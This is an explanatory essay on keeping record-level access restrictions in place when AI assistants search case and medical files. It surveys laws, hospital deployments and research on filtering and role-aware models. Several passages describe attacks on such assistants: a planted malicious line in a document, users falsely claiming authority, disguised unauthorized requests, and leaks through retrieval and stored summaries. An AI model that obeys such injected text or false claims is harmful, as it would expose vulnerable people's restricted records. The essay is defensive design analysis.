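# Making AI assistants honor need-to-know restrictions in sensitive records

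## How restricted records work and where a language model meets them

Hospitals, councils and social-services agencies keep their files on the people they serve in software called a case management system. One file may hold assessments, care plans, letters, visit notes, medical results and payments. Few employees need all of that, and some of it could get a person hurt if the wrong employee read it, so these organizations limit who may open which record. Many of them now also use language-model assistants, which take a question in ordinary English, search the records and write an answer. A language model produces text from whatever text it receives and has no access rules of its own. It is an open question whether the limits still hold when an assistant does the searching.

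### Who may open a file

*Mosaic case management system*, the London borough of Camden's policy for its social-care software, describes a common arrangement. Mosaic holds assessments, plans and services for adults and children, shows them in a single family-based view, and includes a finance module. Once a worker has entered information, the software copies it from form to form to save typing.

The basic control in such systems is role-based access control, which gives people permissions only through their job roles. For example, finance staff can open payments and social workers can open case notes. This is easy to administer because a new employee only needs to be assigned a role, but it doesn't account for personal connections, such as when a record concerns an employee's spouse or neighbor. Those cases need record-level restrictions, which limit access to a single file, note or field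 even for people whose role would normally let them open it.

Before Camden's staff get a login, they must declare whether they or their family, friends or neighbors have records on the system, so that the council can restrict those files. The council also restricts files where a service user faces a high risk, such as serious domestic abuse or child abduction, and files on celebrities and on children placed for adoption. Most staff lose access to a restricted file. The allocated workers and their managers keep it, as do the emergency duty team, the team that screens safeguarding referrals, heads of service and directors. Two technical roles also keep access, one for data staff and one for the people who run the software.

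Roles and restrictions only approximate the need-to-know principle, under which a person sees no more than their current task requires. A social-work role may open hundreds of families' notes to a worker who has twenty families, and the software does not check what the worker is currently doing. Camden closes part of this gap by auditing for staff who open records not allocated to them, their own records, or those of relatives. Many hospital systems also offer break-the-glass, an override that opens a restricted record at once, after a warning and usually a stated reason, and logs the access for review.

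### An invented case

A mother has left a violent partner and moved with her children to an address the partner does not know. The council's family-services team works with her, and its members can read her ordinary case notes, except for one who is the partner's cousin. A record-level restriction blocks that person from the whole file. Only two named workers can see the address. The clinician who treats her can read a psychologist's note about her. A finance clerk can see only the payments made to her.

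Someone now types a request into the assistant: summarize this family's situation. The right answer depends on who typed it.

| Who asks | What the summary may draw on |
|---|---|
| One of the two named workers | The ordinary case notes and the address |
| Another member of the family-services team | The ordinary case notes |
| The treating clinician | The psychologist's note |
| The finance clerk | The payments |
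| The partner's cousin | Nothing |

The cousin and the ordinary team member hold the same role. An assistant that checks only roles would give both of them the notes, so it would fail where failure is most dangerous. The restrictions in this file are also more specific than Camden's, which cover a whole case. If the council could only lock or unlock the entire file, it would have to either show the address to the whole team or hide the case notes from people who need them for their work.

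### The path of a request

The request passes through six steps, and a restriction can fail at any of them.

**Login.** The cousin signs in, and the case system has a block attached to the cousin's name. The result depends on how the council connected the assistant. With inherited permissions, the assistant can open only what its user can open, so the cousin's request finds nothing. With a service account, the assistant has its own login, often with wider access than any one user, and the case system checks that login's permissions instead. The login has no block, so the assistant gets the file, and the cousin gets the summary unless another program checks the cousin's name against the restriction. This could easily happen in Camden, where data and IT roles are among those that keep access to restricted files. An engineer who gave an assistant the same access as those roles would have given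 it every restricted case in the borough.

**Retrieval** is the step that searches the records and puts the passages it finds into the text the model will read. In a common design, a program cuts every record into passages in advance and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. When a question comes in, the program converts it the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are nearest. This match is based on subject and takes no account of permission, so the designer has to add a permission check separately, by attaching to each passage the restrictions of the record it came from and keeping them up to date. If the program built its index on Monday and the council restricted the file on Tuesday, the index will hold the old permissions until somebody refreshes it.

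The address can also leak at this step without anyone being negligent, because the council restricted only the address field and the same information may appear elsewhere in the file. A worker who visited last week may have typed the street name into an ordinary case note, and software that copies entries between forms may have put it in several other places. A payment for a rent deposit may name the landlord. The permission check can work correctly on each of these passages and still let the address through. This also happens without AI, but a colleague would have to come across the stray line in a long file, whereas retrieval is designed to find it.

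The passages now go into the **context window**, the text a language model is given to read when it produces an answer. The case system kept the address, the notes and the psychologist's opinion apart, each with its own list of readers, but the context window joins them into one continuous text. A designer can add labels ("restricted to two named workers") and state who is asking, but the labels are more text, and the model can draw on all of it for every word it produces. No access control keeps a labeled passage out of the answer, so whether the label has any effect depends on how the model responds to it.

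Flattening most often begins here. It is the loss of distinctions between readers, so that people with different permissions get the same content. If retrieval has fetched the whole file, the clerk's request and the named worker's request lead to nearly the same context window, and the two people will get different summaries only if the model takes account of who they are. Even a summary that gives the finance clerk two harmless sentences about the children's schooling has flattened the file.

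When the model responds to a request, it can answer someone whose permissions should have led to a refusal (a false permit) or refuse someone who was entitled to the answer (a false refusal). A false refusal can, for example, keep a named worker from getting the address of a family they have to reach tonight. If only false permits are counted, a system looks safer when it refuses more requests, even though it becomes less useful.

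Wording also causes problems. A summary can leave out the address but still mention the new school, which narrows the search to a few streets. A refusal that tells the clerk the psychologist's note is restricted also reveals that the mother has seen a psychologist. For some readers, the only safe answer gives no sign that anything is missing, but it can mislead a reader who assumes the summary is complete.

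**Stored copy.** A restricted address can reach the whole team without anyone opening a record without permission. Suppose a named worker asks for a summary, and the assistant checks the permissions and properly includes the address. The worker then pastes the summary into the file as an ordinary case note. The note is derived text, meaning a summary, draft, memory or index entry that a system has made from records. It takes on the permissions of the place where the worker saved it, so the whole team can read it. If the assistant indexes new notes overnight, retrieval will offer this one to the next colleague who asks about the family, and every permission check will pass.

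**Log.** An ordinary access log records a person, a file and a time, so an auditor can ask why the cousin opened this file on a Sunday. If the assistant used a service account, the log may record only the software's name. Even a log that identifies the right user can be misleading, because the software may retrieve passages from fifty files to answer one question when only three affected the answer. Camden's auditors look for staff who open records not allocated to them, and an assistant that searches broadly for everyone would make that pattern normal. A logging fault doesn't expose records by itself, but it can keep the council from discovering faults at other steps.

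### What the law requires

In the United States, the central rule for health records is the "minimum necessary" standard of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) requires health bodies to make "reasonable efforts" to limit the information they use, disclose or request to what is needed for the purpose. *HIPAA Minimum Necessary Standard (45 CFR 164.502(b))*, a compliance summary its publisher checked against the federal code on 23 May 2026, describes the same duty. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the standard. Under HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, a hospital must identify which persons or classes of persons need access for their jobs, which categories of information they need, and on what conditions. This is close to a legal description of role-based access control. HHS does not require case-by-case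 review of each use.

The standard does not apply when a health-care provider requests or receives information for treatment. HHS also lets hospitals give doctors and nurses the entire medical record as needed, provided their policies state and justify this. In a US hospital, the rule would therefore affect the clerk's summary much more than the clinician's. HIPAA protects a psychotherapist's notes more strongly, generally requiring the patient's authorization before others may use them, but only if the therapist keeps them separate from the rest of the record. An index that merges everything could undermine that protection.

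Stricter rules cover substance-use treatment. Under 42 CFR Part 2, federally assisted programs generally need the patient's written consent before they disclose such records, and staff within a program may share them only with colleagues who need them for their duties. Amendments made in 2024, with a compliance date of 16 February 2026, relaxed some of these rules. A patient can now sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and health-care operations, and a health body that receives records under that consent need not store them separately. But nobody may use the records against the patient in legal proceedings without the patient's consent or a court order. The restriction now applies to what readers may later do with the information rather than to who may read it, so if an assistant's summary omits the source, readers can't tell that the information is restricted.

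The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which Britain has its own version, sets general principles and doesn't prescribe particular roles or filters. Organizations must limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, and must by default restrict how much they process and how accessible it is. The regulation also gives health data extra protection. If an organization let an assistant read a whole file to answer a question about one payment, it would have to explain why that was necessary, whatever the answer contained.

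A newer EU law, the regulation on the European Health Data Space, lets patients restrict health professionals' and providers' access to all or part of their electronic health data. Providers must not be able to see that a patient has used this right, so an assistant that replied "the patient has restricted this section" would break the rule even if it otherwise behaved correctly. The regulation came into force in March 2025, but the right applies only from March 2029, first to patient summaries and prescriptions and later to other data such as test results. The regulation does not cover social-work notes like the mother's.

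England's guidance of 20 November 2026, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), is non-statutory, so it adds no binding duty to these. The department issued it jointly with the health department, mainly for councils that provide children's and adults' social care, and the two departments describe it as a foundation for later resources. The accompanying announcement, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), covers access under the guidance's broad principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. It recommends AI for "searching complex case histories" and does not mention restricted files.

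Older guidance is more concrete about permissions. *Improving case management systems for children's social care services*, last updated in March 2022, tells councils that they should know how to manage access to a system and how it handles alerts when someone attempts access without permission. It assumes that a person is making the attempt. If the cousin clicks on the blocked file, the system raises an alert, but it may not if the cousin asks for the file through an assistant that uses a service account.

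### Assistants that already read the files

By early 2024, North Yorkshire Council had a working trial of an AI search over its children's case system. The Local Government Association's *North Yorkshire Council* reports that the tool, which drew on notes, images and system data, cut the time and cost of some retrieval tasks by 90 percent. The tool also mapped the people around a child and showed links between cases that a worker might miss. Such a map could save a child, but in the invented case it could also put the mother, the partner and the cousin on one page. The council left automatic redaction and several other features for a later phase.

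In hospitals, the company that supplies the record system often provides the assistant too. Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic incorporates AI into charting*, online by December 2025, reports that software from Epic, a large American supplier, summarizes patients' charts, including care given at other organizations, and drafts nurses' end-of-shift notes from chart data. Stanford's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's chart. These products both read the record and add text derived from it.

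It is harder to establish how common this is in social care. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) reports a survey of English councils from November and December 2025, to which 110 of 151 replied. Of these, 79 percent used AI in children's services, but only 4 percent had an AI strategy specific to those services. Among the users, 53 percent, or roughly two in five of all the councils that replied, had Magic Notes, a product made for social workers that drafts records from conversations. The 79 percent includes councils using AI for any task, even one that never touches an existing file, so the share whose assistants search case records is unknown but can be no higher than that. The government did not know the share either. When it opened a call for evidence in March 2026, the Department for Education's *AI & technology in children's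 social care* (2026) reported "limited information" on how councils used these tools in practice.

techUK, a trade body for technology suppliers, calls the use of AI in children's social care exploratory and fragmented, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) notes that many adult-care providers have not yet adopted any AI. Still, Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) estimates that thousands of British social workers and managers use AI tools every day. The incentive is the time these tools can save. The department reports that one cut administrative time by 63 percent in a pilot in Swindon's adult services.

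### Four views of how to keep the limits

People who build and study these systems disagree about where on the path to enforce a restriction. Some think software should check permissions first and filter the records, so that text the user may not read never enters the context window. Others think filters will always miss facts that have moved, so developers should train the model itself to know who may be told what. A third group starts from contextual integrity, the theory that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. They want the system to judge each flow by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and terms. A fourth view, borrowed from emergency medicine, is that a wrongly locked record can do as much harm as an open one, so staff should be able to override a restriction when they must and answer for it in a review afterward.

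## The case for filtering records before the model reads them

The main argument for filtering is that a language model cannot reveal a record it never received. If ordinary software removes the restricted text first, the partner's cousin won't get the mother's address even if the model misreads the request, ignores its instructions or obeys a malicious line hidden in a document.

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) add in *Privacy Conductor* that a program should decide who may see a record, rather than the model. A model's judgment can change with the wording of the request, and even a better model would only probably be right. A program that checks a name against a list gives the same result every time, and whoever wrote the list can be held responsible for it. The position paper *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) also concludes that only deterministic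 enforcement reliably prevents leaks.

### What the filter guarantees

Computer scientists state the guarantee by comparing two record stores. Let D and D′ be two versions of the council's records that agree on everything user u may read. They may differ in any way at all in the rest. The assistant keeps the restrictions if its answers to u have the same probability distribution in both versions, whatever u asks. (The comparison has to be between distributions because a model picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently twice.) Write R(D, u) for the records in D that u may read, and A(q, D, u) for the assistant's answer to question q. The condition is then:

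If filtering two sets of records for a user leaves the same records, then the assistant's answers to any question from that user have the same probability distribution for both sets.

In the invented case, let D be the real records and D′ a copy in which the mother lives across town. Suppose the address appears only in its restricted field. An ordinary member of the family-services team isn't allowed to read that field, so D and D′ are identical in everything this person is allowed to read. If the assistant meets the condition, nothing the team member types can help them work out which version is real.

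Wutschitz, Köpf and their Microsoft colleagues (2023) adapted this definition for machine-learning systems in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*. It comes from older security research, where it is called non-interference. They assumed a strong attacker who logs in under their own name but can send any question and inspect the model's internals.

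In 2007, Wang, Yu and colleagues proved in *On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases* that a database system that meets a similar condition for a single query also withstands long series of queries and users who pool their answers. This gives it a large advantage over a model that is given a secret and told to keep it. If such a model reveals the address once in a thousand requests, a user who keeps asking will eventually get it.

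Record text can reach an answer from three places: the context window, the model's weights (the numbers it learned during training) and any memory the assistant keeps between conversations. The condition holds if restricted records have not influenced any of them.

Filtering keeps records that a user may not see out of the context window, but it does not protect records in the model's weights. If a developer fine-tunes (further trains) one shared model on all the case files, the model can memorize text from them and repeat it. Wutschitz and colleagues conclude that only people entitled to read the whole training set could safely use such a model. A separate model for each set of permissions would meet this condition, but somebody would have to retrain models whenever permissions changed. A model that is trained on public data and retrieves records under access lists also meets it and needs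 no retraining. In Wutschitz and colleagues' tests on two collections of scientific articles, this design was also the most useful of those they compared. The same restrictions must apply to the assistant's memory. If it remembers the address from a named worker's conversation, it must not use that memory to answer anyone else, or to answer the same worker after they leave the case.

When several people will read one answer, Wutschitz and colleagues let the model read only the records that all of them may open. This rule can severely limit the answer. In the invented case, a joint summary for the clinician and the finance clerk would be empty because no record is open to both.

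The guarantee depends on the permissions being right. If the council has given too many people access to a file, or a worker has copied the address into an ordinary note, even a perfect filter will pass the text along. An assistant can also meet the condition by returning nothing, so Wang and colleagues add two requirements. A system should be "sound", meaning its answers contain nothing that the unrestricted answer would not, and "maximum", meaning it returns as much as security allows. A filter that hides half the notes a named worker is permitted to see is secure but not maximum.

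### How the filter works

The simplest way to build the filter is with inherited permissions, because the case system already holds the access rules, so the developer doesn't need to know that one team member is the partner's cousin. Thornton and colleagues make this a design principle, giving the assistant exactly the requester's permissions and no credentials of its own.

With a service account, the developer has to rebuild every rule in the assistant, including the odd ones about relatives and celebrities. If one query leaves out the user's name, it can return any record in the store. But even a council that prefers inherited permissions will probably need a service account, because searching by meaning requires an index of all the records, and the program that builds it must be able to read them all.

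Designers attach permissions to each indexed passage. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) describes an early version in which every document has a list of permitted roles and the program searches only the documents open to the person asking. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes permission tags as a common method, along with separate indexes for groups of users with different permissions. Both methods need permission data when the search runs.

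Checking roles alone wouldn't stop the cousin from opening this family's records. Thornton and colleagues' software, which they call a gate, opens a sensitive record only if the requester has a permitted role and is assigned to the person the record is about. A council could block the cousin by leaving this family off the cousin's assignments.

The search returns only the identifiers of candidate documents. The gate decides on each one from its label and the requester's assignments, and the software then fetches the documents that passed and gives them to the model. The gate never reads the request itself, so the wording of a request can't widen access. Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 requesters, which makes 2,520 possible pairs. It permitted 259 and denied 2,261, with no errors. In 367 of the denied pairs the requester had the right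 role but no assignment, so a system that checked only roles would have more than doubled the number of permitted pairs. The perfect score shows that the code follows its rules, as expected of a short deterministic program, but not that a real clinic's labels and assignments would be right.

Payments, appointments and test results are usually stored in tables, which the database can filter. Under row-level security, a feature of common databases such as PostgreSQL, the database checks whether the current user may see each row. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a table of patient records. The database looks up the user's roles and the permissions those roles carry, then returns only the matching rows. If the assistant runs its queries under the clerk's role, even a query for every row returns only what the clerk may see, so the model doesn't have to write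 the restriction into the query correctly.

Filtering by row can't hide only the mother's address, because the team may read the rest of that row. A database can blank out single fields, but this can produce false answers. Wang and colleagues describe a query that takes a list of all customers and removes those aged 25 or over. One customer, Nick, is 34, but the person asking isn't allowed to see his age. Because his age is blanked out, the query doesn't remove him, and an assistant would confidently report that he is under 25.

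Database controls also have security holes. Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin found in *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* that attackers can bypass ordinary database controls by using advanced features such as views (saved queries that behave like tables) and triggers (actions that run automatically when data changes). They present a mechanism that they prove secure, so the holes can be fixed, but a council can't assume that its existing database meets the formal security condition used in the proof.

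### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose an ordinary team member asks about the family, and the assistant is set to give the model the ten most relevant passages. If it searches all the records first and eight of the top ten passages are restricted, the model gets only two. If it excludes restricted passages before searching, the model gets the ten best passages that the team member may read. Both methods keep restricted text out of the context window, but the first gives a much less complete answer, and the team member may not realize that permitted notes are missing. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, point out that in a hospital, missing a permitted record can change a treatment decision.

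A designer who filters afterward can compensate by searching deeper. Zhong and colleagues model this with a simple formula. Until the results begin to level off, the fraction of the wanted passages that a search recovers is roughly

(candidates examined × share the user may read) ÷ passages wanted.

If the system retrieves ten candidates and the user may read one in five, the user gets only two of the ten passages wanted, as in the example. Getting all ten takes about 50 candidates. In one of the simulated organizations, the average user could read only 3.6 percent of the documents, so getting ten passages would take about 280 candidates.

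The formula leaves out any link between what a question is about and which passages are restricted. In case files, that link can be strong. For the question "Where is the family living now?", the closest matches are likely to be restricted, so a deeper search may go through dozens of them before it reaches anything the team member is allowed to read.

Filtering afterward can also break the formal condition. Suppose the eight restricted passages didn't exist. The same search would return ten permitted passages instead of two, so the answer would change because of records the user may not read. A sparse answer to a question about a psychologist might suggest that the records contain something restricted. Thornton and colleagues point out that if software ranks results using restricted content, the order can also reveal information, so their gate runs before the software fetches anything. Filtering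 first is therefore better on both counts, though harder to make fast.

### Three hospital designs

ChatEHR, the assistant at Stanford Health Care, inherits its user's permissions. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) explains that the chat window sits inside the hospital's Epic record system and automatically picks up the user's credentials and which patient's chart is open. All requests to language models pass through one hospital-run gateway that handles authorization and logging.

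*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which can load a patient's whole timeline into the context window, splitting it into parts when it is too long. Users can apply need-to-know by hand, because they choose which types of data and which dates to include, but in a third of sessions they included every available type. The model's instructions, which the paper prints in full, tell it to rely on one patient's notes and contain no rule about who is asking. Any restriction must therefore take effect before the model receives the notes. This matters because the hospital opened the tool to about 7,000 physicians and other clinicians in September 2025, and 1,075 people had become routine users by the time of the paper, with more than 23,000 sessions.

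Neither account explains what happens to restricted notes. An assistant that inherits the user's credentials should receive the same notes the user sees on screen, if the service that fetches the data applies the same limits to each note. That service also caches frequently used data, and Stanford HAI does not say whether each user has a separate cache. More than half of the sessions drew on records from outside organizations. If another hospital had restricted a note, the restriction would have to come with the note, and Shah and colleagues do not discuss this.

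*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a narrower tool, made by Epic, at the University of California, San Diego. Physicians picked notes from the list in the patient's chart, and the tool summarized them. It accepted hospital discharge summaries and notes by emergency and outpatient physicians. The list works as the filter, since physicians can't select a note that it doesn't show. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 words, including the summary, and 27 of the physicians' comments concerned this limit. The limit accidentally kept most of a long chart away from the model, and newer tools don't have it.

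Kahl and colleagues studied the quality of the summaries. They do not say whether the list hid restricted notes, or whether a psychiatric clinic's notes counted as outpatient notes. Ten physicians tried the tool in a test environment in August and September 2024, so the results are not evidence of how restrictions work in daily use.

*Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (Guan, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) describes MediRAG, a research design for questions that span several hospitals. MediRAG has two layers of policy. A gate policy determines whether a user may query a particular hospital's search system, and a document policy then filters what that system retrieves. Both refuse access unless a rule allows it. The first layer is useful because a hospital can turn away outsiders without examining its records one by one. But the policies describe users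 by organization, role and department, and the cousin shares all three with the rest of the team. Blocking the cousin would require a rule about that one person, and Guan and colleagues do not say whether the document policies can include one.

Chen (2024), in *Policy-Based Access Control in Federated Clinical Question Answering*, did test the permissions of a similar system. Chen simulated three hospitals and asked the same question under user profiles with different levels of access. Profiles with less access got less information from the records, as intended. Chen also measured how much the missing records affected the quality of the answers, which is the right comparison for assessing false refusals.

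### Engineering objections

Critics say that the formal guarantee assumes tidier systems than hospitals and councils have. Wutschitz and colleagues, for example, assume that every change of permission takes effect instantly, but permissions copied into an index can be out of date. The best solution is to keep permissions out of the index, or to use the copies there only for initial filtering. Either way, the software checks each record the search returns against the live case system before fetching its text. Checking 50 records takes 50 quick lookups, which seems worthwhile to avoid showing someone a newly restricted address.

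Live checks at retrieval don't help with text that the model already has. A worker who loses access at three o'clock may still have a conversation open from two o'clock, with the notes in its context window. The survey *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes role-based control as usual practice in retrieval systems, but objects that checking a user's identity only before retrieval is not enough. The software could meet this objection by checking permissions again at every message and removing text that the user may no longer read, but developers would have to build this as an extra feature.

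Documents that mix open and restricted material are harder to filter. A visit note may have nine ordinary paragraphs and one that mentions the psychologist. Thornton and colleagues label whole documents, so their gate must release all of the note or none of it. A designer could label each paragraph separately, but somebody would have to read years of old notes, and it is tempting to give that job to a language model.

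Thornton and colleagues tested the shortcut on whole documents, using six models in seven configurations. The models matched the human sensitivity label for 78 to 86 percent of documents. They did worse at listing the roles that may read a document, matching the human list exactly for 23 to 80 percent. When the same model labeled the same documents five times, 13 to 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed between rounds.

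Only one person wrote the human labels, so some mismatches may be reasonable disagreements, but that doesn't explain the changes between rounds. The likely reason is that a document's text shows what it is about, while the organization decides who may read it. Thornton and colleagues suggest having models draft the descriptive labels and accountable staff approve the list of readers, but they haven't tested this. Until staff have done that, the safe choice is to give a mixed note the strictest label that any part of it needs, though this causes more false refusals.

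Filtering records by permission can be fast with only a moderate increase in storage. A separate index for each group of users makes searches fast but duplicates shared records. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, which had 1,000 users and 100 roles, one index per role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a single shared index, and one index per user took up to 408 times. Their method, HoneyBee, groups roles whose permissions overlap. It ran up to six times faster than row-level security on a shared index and used 1.4 times the storage. Han and colleagues report a later method that was about 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee in tests where each user had one role.

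Zhong and colleagues used Wikipedia articles and invented permissions, so their exact figures may not carry over to case files, where exceptions for individual people make neat groups harder to form. But most questions in casework are about one family or one patient. If the software first narrows the search to that file, it has perhaps a few thousand passages to search and can compare the question with every permitted one. Han and colleagues found this faster than a specialized index when the collection is small. Searching everyone's records at once takes more computation, as when a council looks for families with similar histories.

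Scheduled jobs are the most awkward case, because they have no user whose permissions the software could inherit. Stanford runs seven such automations on groups of records. One checks whether patients could move to a less intensive unit, which saves staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day. Shah and colleagues do not say whose permissions these jobs use.

Two recent frameworks for company AI systems treat software as needing its own permissions. *CAGE-1* (2026) warns against treating a user's access and an AI agent's access as interchangeable. *AGL-1* (2026) would have the system check whether a user, agent or workflow may use a document for the purpose at hand. A hospital following this advice would give the transfer job its own service account that can open only the data types the job needs. This limits what the job can read, but the hospital would still have to decide who may read its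 output.

When a nightly job drafts a summary for the whole family-services team, a good starting point is to use only records that every member may open. With the cousin on the team, no records qualify, so the software would have to exclude the cousin from the recipients or prepare a separate version for each reader when they open the summary.

Some tasks can't follow the rule because their purpose is to give people a result based on records they may not read. A bed manager may need to know that a patient can be moved without seeing the notes that explain why. Wutschitz and colleagues use the term declassification for a deliberate decision to let more people see something. Here, a named official would decide that bed managers may see the one-word result but not the notes. The result still reveals a little about the notes, but the hospital has chosen what to reveal and to whom.

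## The case for training the model to know who may be told

A filter controls what a model reads when it answers, but it can't remove what the model has already learned. If a council has fine-tuned its assistant on the case files, the partner's cousin could get a memorized address with a request that retrieves no records. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici warn in *DOMBA* that training on restricted collections could expose their contents to people without permission to see them.

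Supporters of training also object that whole-document filters are too coarse for notes that mix open and restricted text. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that access control determines whether a model gets a text but not how the model uses it. Once a mixed note is in the context window, the model has to separate the restricted text from the open text as it writes, so developers need to change the model.

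The objection about mixed text applies more widely than the one about memorization. A council can avoid the memorization problem by not fine-tuning on restricted records, and Wutschitz and colleagues' results suggest that it may lose little by doing so. But any assistant that reads case files will encounter mixed notes.

### Separate weights for each group of records

Developers can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights by adding a small set of new ones, called an adapter. In the common type, known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), they leave each large table of weights W alone and train two thin tables, B and A. The software then uses

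W + B × A

in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, they hold about 524,000 between them. Because W never changes, switching off the adapter removes everything the model learned from the new data.

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) uses adapters for access control. It groups records that require the same credentials into security domains and trains one adapter per domain. When someone sends a request, the surrounding software looks up which domains that person may use and switches on only those adapters, whatever the person types.

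They call enforcement correct if every response to every user is relevant. A response is relevant if the model produced it with the weights trained on the domains that user may open, plus general weights that belong to no domain. This definition depends on which weights the model used, not on what the answer says, so the researchers can prove that it holds from how the software routes training data and requests. The design also meets the formal condition for filtering. If someone edits a record in a domain the user may not open, only adapters that stay off for that user will change, so the user's answers keep the same probability distribution.

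A proof about the design doesn't rule out bugs in the software, so Jayaraman and colleagues also propose a measure for auditors, the access advantage. The auditor asks a question about one domain while logged in as a user who may open it, then asks it again as a user who may not. The access advantage is

average of (score with permission − score without permission).

One version scores the quality of the answers. The other uses membership inference, which estimates whether a given text was part of a model's training data. The auditor switches on one domain's adapter and checks whether membership inference can tell that domain's training texts from another's. On the main scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

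Jayaraman and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on five public datasets with 3 to 10 domains each. With one domain switched on, average separation scores were between 0.93 and 1.00 on four of the datasets. The fifth was a single collection of medical articles that an algorithm had divided into ten groups, and average scores there ranged from 0.77 to 1.00. When the researchers trained one shared adapter and specified the permitted domain only in the prompt, scores stayed near 0.5.

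These are averages over many texts, so they are a poor guide to whether a single line has leaked. If a worker has typed the mother's address into an ordinary note, the adapter for ordinary notes will learn it, and the audit will still show excellent separation.

Separate adapters can also be less useful because each one learns from less data, a problem *DOMBA* also raises. When asked new short factual questions in ten subjects, Llama gave the exact answer 17 percent of the time with one shared adapter and 2 percent of the time with separate ones. The two designs performed about equally well on most of the other datasets.

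Combining domains is harder. A named worker needs both the ordinary notes and the address, and Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways to provide such access:

- **Activate** switches on all the permitted adapters and averages their effects. Performance collapses beyond two domains.
- **Merge** combines the adapters' weights in advance. It copes better with several domains, but still gets worse as the number grows.
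- **Union** trains a new adapter on the pooled records for each combination of domains that some user holds. It gives the best answers but needs the most training.

With n domains there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, or more than 1,000 for ten domains. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organizations to have far fewer, but they acknowledge that their approach has trouble beyond a handful of domains.

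*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) adds a step that picks adapters by subject. In its hospital example, a cardiologist and a finance employee both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The software ranks the adapters by how well they match the question, excludes those the person may not use and applies the best match that remains. The cardiologist's answer draws on patients' payments, and the finance employee's draws on payroll and supply costs.

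Fleshman and colleagues tested four models with about 7 billion weights each, treating 21 websites as restricted groups. They gave a model the first half of a web page and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The restriction had a large effect. Llama 2 scored 2.4 when the software could use the right adapter and 15.2 when it couldn't.

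But mixing adapters erased the benefit. With the two best-matching adapters combined, Llama 2 scored 19.5, worse than its score without access to the right adapter. Two of the other three models showed the same pattern. This is a serious problem for casework, where most people are entitled to several kinds of record.

### Training on examples labeled by role

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained one model to answer or refuse a question depending on the user's role. They invented two organizations with 20 roles each. For every question, they picked the lowest role that may ask it and made four training examples. That role and its direct superior get the answer, while a subordinate (or someone in another branch) and a role that doesn't exist get a refusal. The software puts the role in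 front of each question, where the user can't edit it.

Some of the questions came from a public collection that an algorithm had grouped and assigned to roles, and the language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rest. Each version of the data had 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test cases. The researchers fine-tuned six models with 3 to 8 billion weights, both to write full answers and to output only "permit" or "deny". They also trained six smaller classifiers for the permit-or-deny task.

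On the questions written by GPT-4.1 mini, the best models that wrote full answers made the right decision 85 percent of the time, but their false-permit rate was about 30 percent. The best permit-or-deny model was right 89 percent of the time, with a false-permit rate of 25 percent and a false-refusal rate of 2 percent. It almost always refused nonexistent roles. Most of its errors involved garbled role names or real employees asking for something outside their role, and such requests from employees happen in every organization.

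Training with roles had a negligible effect on answer quality. Models trained with roles averaged 3.93 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.90 for models trained without them. Training also helped models resist users who falsely claimed authority, for instance by typing that they were the CEO. One model resisted 70 percent of such attempts, and adding similar attempts to its training raised that to 87 percent.

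A council couldn't accept a false-permit rate of 25 percent for the mother's file. Even a model that made no errors would give the cousin the ordinary notes, because it checks only roles. The council could create a role just for the cousin, but Almheiri and colleagues offer no way to add or change roles after training. They also didn't test the models on retrieved records, which a case-file assistant would normally use.

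### Writing out the decision before the answer

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, train a model to write down an access decision before it answers. The software puts the user's permission labels in the system prompt (instructions that the user can't edit) and attaches a label to each retrieved passage. If the finance clerk asks about the mother, the model first lists the labels on the question and the passages, then the clerk's own labels, then whether they match. Only after that does it write an answer or a refusal. In probability terms:

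P(steps, answer | request) = P(steps | request) × P(answer | request, steps)

The training data pairs the same kinds of question with users who have the right labels, the wrong labels or no labels, so the model can't succeed by looking at the question alone.

Li and colleagues tested three models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, on five datasets. Two covered knowledge in the models' weights, two covered answers from supplied documents, and one covered commands to phone apps. The models refused nearly 100 percent of unauthorized requests. When attackers disguised their requests, at most 0.27 percent of those from users with the wrong labels succeeded, but the smallest model let through up to 9 percent of those from users with no labels.

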